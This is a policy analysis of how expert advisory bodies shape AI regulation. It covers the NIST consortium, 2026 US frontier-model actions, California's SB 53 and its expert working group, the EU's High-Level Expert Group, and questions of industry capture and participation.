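The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board shows how little an executive order protects an advisory body. Biden's order called for the board, and the department announced its 22 members in April 2024. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, several civil-rights leaders, and Givens, who later defended NIST's institute. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and helped produce a framework for it that November. In January 2025, about nine months after the members were announced, the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including this one.

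Congress requires the National AI Advisory Committee by statute, but the committee may no longer be working. Requiring a committee by law does not ensure that it stays useful.

Both a statute and a contract supported the NIST consortium. NIST presented it in 2023 as a way to carry out Biden's order, but the founding notice also cited other legal authority, including the law on cooperative research agreements and a provision on AI standards that Congress had passed in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. All of this remained in force when Trump revoked the order. In the 2026 notice, NIST cited the 2020 Act again, along with one of Trump's orders in place of Biden's.

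Revoking the order did not cancel the members' contracts, so NIST could restart the consortium without recruiting everyone again. But NIST can amend the contracts, so they protect membership much better than they protect the subject of the work.

| Body | Basis | What happened after the change of course |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security board | Executive order | Ended in January 2025 |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Statute requiring it | Still required, but possibly inactive |
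| NIST consortium | Contracts, under statutes that allow but do not require it | Survived with a new name and purpose |
| UK institute | Government decision | Survived with a new name and narrower subject |

These cases are too few to prove that the legal basis made the difference. The consortium may have survived mainly because the new administration had a use for measurement. If Lutnick had thought NIST's work on AI was worthless, he could probably have let the consortium end, since no law required NIST to hold a meeting.

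The most durable design would be a statute that names both the body and its subject. The EU's scientific panel comes closest, because the AI Act assigns it the task of warning the AI Office about systemic risks from general-purpose models. The Commission cannot remove that task by sending the members an amendment. EU legislators could still change the Act, but only in public, and critics would have time to object.

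### Where the US made decisions on frontier models in 2026

While NIST was relaunching the consortium, the White House was making the most important decisions about advanced AI elsewhere.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for examining models before release. The framework encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order as focused on cybersecurity, and the order's first deadlines concern defending the government's own networks (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

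The framework soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, concluded that the government now had a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

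Biden's order required companies to report safety data. The Trump administration revoked it and removed "safety" from NIST's documents, but it later took a model off the market, so it had not lost interest in dangerous AI. It also removed much of the public's opportunity to see and comment on the decisions. A researcher can send NIST a comment on how to measure uplift, but has no comparable way to object to the decision to hold back a particular model.

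On 29 September, the day of the "super intelligence" order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, according to Basu. Trump called it "morally binding", which presumably means no court could enforce it. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

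The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much this achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Its members also include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

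Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Through such an organization, an industry makes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under a government agency's supervision. Clayton knows the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American stockbrokers.

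### Whether outsiders have a seat

Academics and civil-society groups appear to have no formal role in any of these arrangements. The framework is between the government and developers, only companies signed the accord, and no reported member of the force represents a university or a nonprofit. Because the administration has been secretive about the framework, it is impossible to rule out that some researchers advise on it informally.

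Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Universities are not on that list, though an academic could presumably contribute through a public interest group. The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, so it has no obvious duty to publish what these groups tell it or to answer them.

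The other role is testing. The accord calls for outside evaluators, and research groups such as METR already do this work. Being able to tell a company that a safeguard fails may matter more than having a seat on a committee. But under a voluntary accord, the company probably chooses the evaluator and decides how much access to give, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

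A self-regulatory organization could give outsiders more power than either role, depending on its rules. FINRA's board includes people from outside the securities industry, and an AI body could reserve seats for academics and consumer groups. Researchers who want such seats should ask for them before the companies write the bylaws. They can also publish their advice without an invitation. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations did so within four days of the force's announcement, and his priorities included self-regulation.

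## Who is heard, and whether advice changes decisions

It is hard to find out whether anyone acted on expert advice. California's 2025 law on advanced AI and the EU's AI Act are good cases because in each, a government convened experts, published their work and then passed a law on the same subject. Both laws clearly include some of the experts' ideas. But legislators might have adopted many of these ideas anyway, and industry opponents got some of the strictest proposals removed.

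### Why agreement proves little

Suppose a government asks ten scientists whether AI companies should have to report accidents. They say yes, and a year later the government passes a law that requires reports. The scientists may have persuaded the government, or officials may have already decided and chosen scientists who agreed with them, or a serious accident may have convinced everyone.

There are four common ways to investigate, and each can mislead.

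Comparing texts, as with the drafts of NIST's misuse guideline, can show that wording passed from one document to another, especially if the wording is unusual. It cannot detect advice that left no trace in a published document.

An agreement rate is the share of a committee's recommendations that an agency follows. It covers many decisions, so one coincidental match matters less. But a committee could score 100% by recommending only what the agency already wanted.

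Interviews can reveal private arguments and motives, but people forget, and they often have a reason to exaggerate the influence of advice, because advisers like to think they mattered and officials like to seem open-minded.

A comparison case is a similar decision made without the advice. If two states passed nearly the same law and only one had an expert panel, the panel probably wasn't essential. The comparison is convincing only if the states are otherwise alike and neither copied the other.

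### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, build in a way to shut the models down and undergo outside audits. Newsom wanted rules based on firmer evidence, and asked three experts to study the question: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report on 17 June. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

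*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report, endorses no particular bill. Its main principle, "trust but verify", means that companies should publish more about their models and outsiders should be able to check what they publish. The table compares the report's advice with the enacted law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| What the working group advised | What SB 53 contains |
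|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it |
| Companies should disclose how much time and access outside testers had, and how independent they were | Large developers must summarize the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Independent researchers who test models need legal protection | No such protection |
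| Whistleblower protections could cover dangers that break no law | Employees who handle safety risks can report a "specific and substantial danger" |
| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report within 15 days, and the public may report too |
| The amount of computing used in training should not be the only test of which models to regulate | The definition of a frontier model depends only on computing, but the heaviest duties also depend on revenue |
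| Governments should be able to update such thresholds | A state department recommends updates every year, but the legislature has to make them |

Two of the findings at the start of SB 53 also repeat sentences from the report almost exactly. These findings impose no duties, so they were easy to copy.

A less prominent clause in SB 53 is better evidence that the advice had an effect. Bommasani and colleagues recommended judging any threshold by how early a developer can tell whether it applies, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. The clause requires the Department of Technology to consider the same three things in the same order, and both texts use the unusual term "external verifiability". These criteria were in the bill by 8 July, three weeks after the final report, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

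The timing of the main disclosure rules is also consistent with the working group having influenced them. The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That version mainly concerned whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Wiener announced the new transparency provisions on 9 July. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said they would codify the working group's recommendations.

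But the group did not invent the idea of making companies disclose their safety plans. SB 1047 had included safety protocols the year before, and the largest developers were already publishing plans voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills with similar disclosure rules. California might well have passed such a law without the group.

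Both politicians credited the experts. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) calls the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report". *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) presents the bill as enacting those recommendations. Each man had a reason to give this credit. Newsom could show that vetoing the earlier bill had led to a better one. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and a bill based on the governor's own report would be awkward for him to veto, whatever he thought of the evidence. The same three experts might have had much less influence with a report that nobody had commissioned.

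### What opponents removed from SB 53

In July 2025 an Assembly committee strengthened the bill by requiring annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the July hearing, the requirement was meant to carry out the working group's advice on outside assessment.

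The audits were gone by September. The committee's September analysis of *SB 53* (2025) explains that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had also:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential

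Another, smaller change went directly against the experts' advice. The July bill would have made developers disclose how much time and access outside testers had, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the company had put on what they could reveal. This requirement closely followed the working group's report, but the final law lets developers satisfy it with a much vaguer summary.

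The bill's opponents included the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Anthropic supported the bill. The committee attributed the cuts to opposition but didn't say which opponent obtained which change. Most of the provisions that match the experts' report have no official explanation as direct as that.

The working group probably improved the law's details and made it easier for Newsom to sign, but it probably did not create the demand for transparency. It could not protect its advice on outside testing once negotiations began.

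The National AI Advisory Committee, whose advice federal agencies don't have to follow, recommended a system for reporting AI incidents before the California report did. Some of the people who wrote that recommendation also worked on the California report, which repeated and developed it. SB 53 now requires incident reports, though the committee may not deserve the credit, because SB 1047 had also included them. Still, advice that one government ignores could plausibly reach another through people who advise both.

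### The EU expert group and the AI Act

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. Its 52 members wrote ethics guidelines, which the Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy and good data management, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists all seven in its introduction and credits the group. Several also resemble binding rules for high-risk systems, whose providers must allow for human oversight, manage training data properly, give users adequate information and make the systems accurate and robust. Environmental well-being, by contrast, appears mainly in provisions on voluntary codes of conduct.

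This is strong evidence that the guidelines influenced the Act's language. It is weaker evidence that they changed its rules, because many organizations were publishing similar lists at the time and existing EU product law already supplied much of the legal structure.

When the guidelines came out, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, called them a case of "ethical white-washing" in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. His broader charge, reported in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), was that companies encourage debates about ethics to create an illusion of action and put off real regulation.

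Metzinger's complaint stemmed from his work helping to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He said industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines".

Ursula Pachl, who represented consumers in the group, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. A section on long-term risks, including the possibility of extremely intelligent systems, was also missing from the final text. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, was also disappointed, having worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use.

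Pachl and Metzinger had both lost the argument, so they are not neutral witnesses. But they came from different fields and gave the same account, and Bonefeld-Dahl did not dispute it when asked. Industry members therefore probably got the red lines removed.

In passages from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote that he was "not proud" of the guidelines, which were a compromise, but he also called them "the best in the world on the subject".

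He was disappointed again in February 2020, when the Commission published a white paper on regulating AI. He and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, argued that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

The charge of ethics washing seems too strong as a description of the whole process, because the Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, two years after the guidelines. If some companies hoped the guidelines would replace regulation, they failed, though they may have gained some time.

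Some of the dropped proposals also reappeared in later EU policy. The AI Act prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, and the EU's code of practice requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of them. The expert group had itself recommended a ban on mass scoring in a second document in June 2019. Metzinger's drafts were probably not the main cause of these measures. The European Parliament and campaigners pressed for prohibitions over several years, and ChatGPT made the risks of general-purpose models much more urgent politically.

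### What larger studies have found

Two laws are too few to show how often governments follow advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers much better data because its advisory committees vote on specific questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

In *JAMA Health Forum*, Daval and colleagues (2023) compared FDA advisory committee votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later actions. The FDA acted in line with 88% of the votes. It granted approval after 97% of favorable votes but withheld it after only 67% of unfavorable ones. An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found more disagreement (22%) between 2008 and 2015, but covered a wider range of medical products.

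These figures probably overstate the committees' influence. The FDA writes the questions and gives the members its own staff's analysis before they vote, so a committee may be agreeing with the agency instead of persuading it. The unfavorable votes are more informative. After about a third of them, the FDA approved the drug anyway, so a committee cannot block an approval. Nobody knows how many of the other two-thirds the FDA would have rejected even without a vote.

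We can't learn much about AI from the percentages, because a drug committee answers a narrow question shortly before a decision, while a NIST task group may spend a year on a template that companies can ignore. But the method would be easy to borrow. If a task group voted on whether a test was reliable enough to recommend, anyone could later compare the vote with the guideline.

Research on public comments is closer to what NIST does. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of how US agencies respond to comments. One, by Love, covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies did not change the binding text in response to about two-thirds of the comments they cited. They often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this partly to protect themselves in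 court.

An organization named in an agency's reply should therefore not assume that it had any influence. This may be less of a problem with NIST's guidelines, because NIST has no legal duty to respond to comments on them and so has less reason to mention a comment just for show.

Studies disagree about who benefits from commenting. Early research found little evidence that businesses had an unfair advantage, but later work with more data found that they had disproportionate influence on final rules. Computational studies of large numbers of comments found, at best, weak links between commenters' requests and the content of the rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

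Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on AI, submitted in response to 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

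This suggests that companies are not overwhelming agencies with research through public comments. But the study measured the evidence people supplied, not whether officials used it. A company can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials may value that more than a long list of citations.

The sample also excludes most members of the public. The researchers left out 10,452 comments, mainly because they were shorter than two pages, and individuals wrote about 80% of those comments. A minimum length makes sense in a study of evidence, but it may exclude somebody harmed by an AI system who needs only one page to describe what happened.

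### Who gets a seat

NIST's consortium has never published a breakdown of its membership by type, so the table's NIST figures are counted from its first member list, from February 2024. The list has 224 entries, excluding one duplicate. Banks, law firms and consultancies are counted as companies, university research centers as universities, and nonprofit hospitals and research contractors as nonprofits. The figures for the EU's expert group come from slides by Metzinger (2019).

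| Type of member | NIST consortium, February 2024 | EU expert group, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 (52%) | 23 (44%) |
| Universities and academics | 38 (17%) | 19 (37%) |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 48 (21%) | 10 (19%) |
| Industry and professional associations | 18 (8%) | Not counted separately |
| Government bodies | 3 (1%) | None |

A few of the classifications for NIST are debatable. For instance, the Coalition for Health AI, which counts here as an association, includes both hospitals and technology companies. Reclassifying such cases would still leave companies with about half of the entries.

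The companies include a seed producer, several banks and a tractor maker, as well as OpenAI and Google, and they do not all want the same things. A bank that buys AI systems, for example, may want stricter testing than the company selling them. The nonprofits are just as varied, and only about eight of the 48 work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI.

Companies also have a majority in JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members in its 2025 investigation *Bias Baked In* and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies.

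These counts show who could take part but don't measure how much each member spoke. Large companies can staff more groups than small nonprofits can, so working time may be even more unbalanced than membership.

### How industry could capture AI policy

Regulatory capture occurs when public policy comes to favor the industry it governs over the public interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it or steer it toward some goals and away from others.

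They described several ways this could happen. They most often raised agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about; it came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which researchers who depend on a company's money or computers become reluctant to criticize it, came up in ten, and information management, in which a company controls what officials learn, came up in nine. Seven experts also mentioned officials' deference to people with high status in the industry, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

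The interviews help identify how capture could happen, but they don't show how often it does. They record the opinions of 17 people, and an expert who already distrusts companies may mistake an ordinary disagreement for capture.

Governments have good reason to include companies, because companies have the models, the records of how people use them and the staff who know how the models work. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the companies supplying this expertise have interests of their own.

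The oil industry shows how serious this problem can be. Bommasani and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. A government that wanted the best climate projections had good reason to ask Exxon, but could not rely on what Exxon chose to tell it. Some commenters on the draft California report thought such comparisons were unfair because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. That is a real difference, but outsiders still need a way to check whether the reports are complete.

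*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) challenges the focus on AI companies. It argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors, and that many other groups could try to sway a regulator. The second point is important because an association of lawyers, for example, might use safety concerns to stop people from getting cheap legal advice from a chatbot. But the first point doesn't address the interviewed experts' concerns, because they were more worried about weak rules than about rules that exclude rivals.

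It is also easy to see capture where there is none. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not prove capture, since the group may be right. The cuts to SB 53 show that opposition mattered, but legislators could have honestly believed that a smaller bill was better. Proving capture would also require evidence that the cuts harmed the public. The EU's separate workshops for model providers do not prove capture by themselves either.

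### What might help

Paying participants would remove the most obvious obstacle for small organizations. NIST's agreements with its consortium members don't allow it to pay them, but Congress could fund a separate grant program for academics and nonprofits. The grants should come from an agency that doesn't write the guidelines, because researchers might hesitate to criticize the people who decide whether to renew their funding. Paying participants is a promising idea, but there seems to be no study showing that it changes what AI advisory groups recommend.

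Reserving seats for academics and civil society does not reliably give them influence. They held 29 of the 52 places in the EU's expert group, and the group still dropped the red lines. It wanted a text that everyone could accept, so a determined minority had a lot of power. Academics also don't automatically side with consumer groups, and some work closely with companies.

SB 53 reserves seats on a new body that would plan CalCompute. Its 14 members would include four people from universities and national laboratories, three from labor organizations, three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists, and four technology experts. The body can start work only if the legislature funds it. Members would get their expenses but no pay, so some might struggle to find the time to take part.

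A seat on an advisory forum would be more valuable if members had the right to publish dissent. Metzinger had to write a newspaper article to explain what he thought the EU guidelines lacked. If the guidelines had included a short minority statement, legislators could have read the case for red lines alongside the compromise. NIST could allow dissent in its consortium simply by no longer requiring members to get its approval for opinion articles.

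Published responses to advice would help people outside the group as well. California's working group published a partial response to the more than 60 submissions on its draft. It summarized the main criticisms and said it disagreed with many of them. But it grouped the comments by theme without naming contributors, so a contributor could not always tell what had happened to a particular suggestion.

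A better response would be a table listing each significant request, the decision and a short reason. International standards committees already keep such tables. Love's findings show that an agency can acknowledge a comment without changing anything, so a table wouldn't guarantee that comments change decisions, but it would at least give outsiders a reason they could challenge. If NIST had published one for its guideline on misuse, readers might know why it removed the advice to consider canceling the release of a dangerous model.
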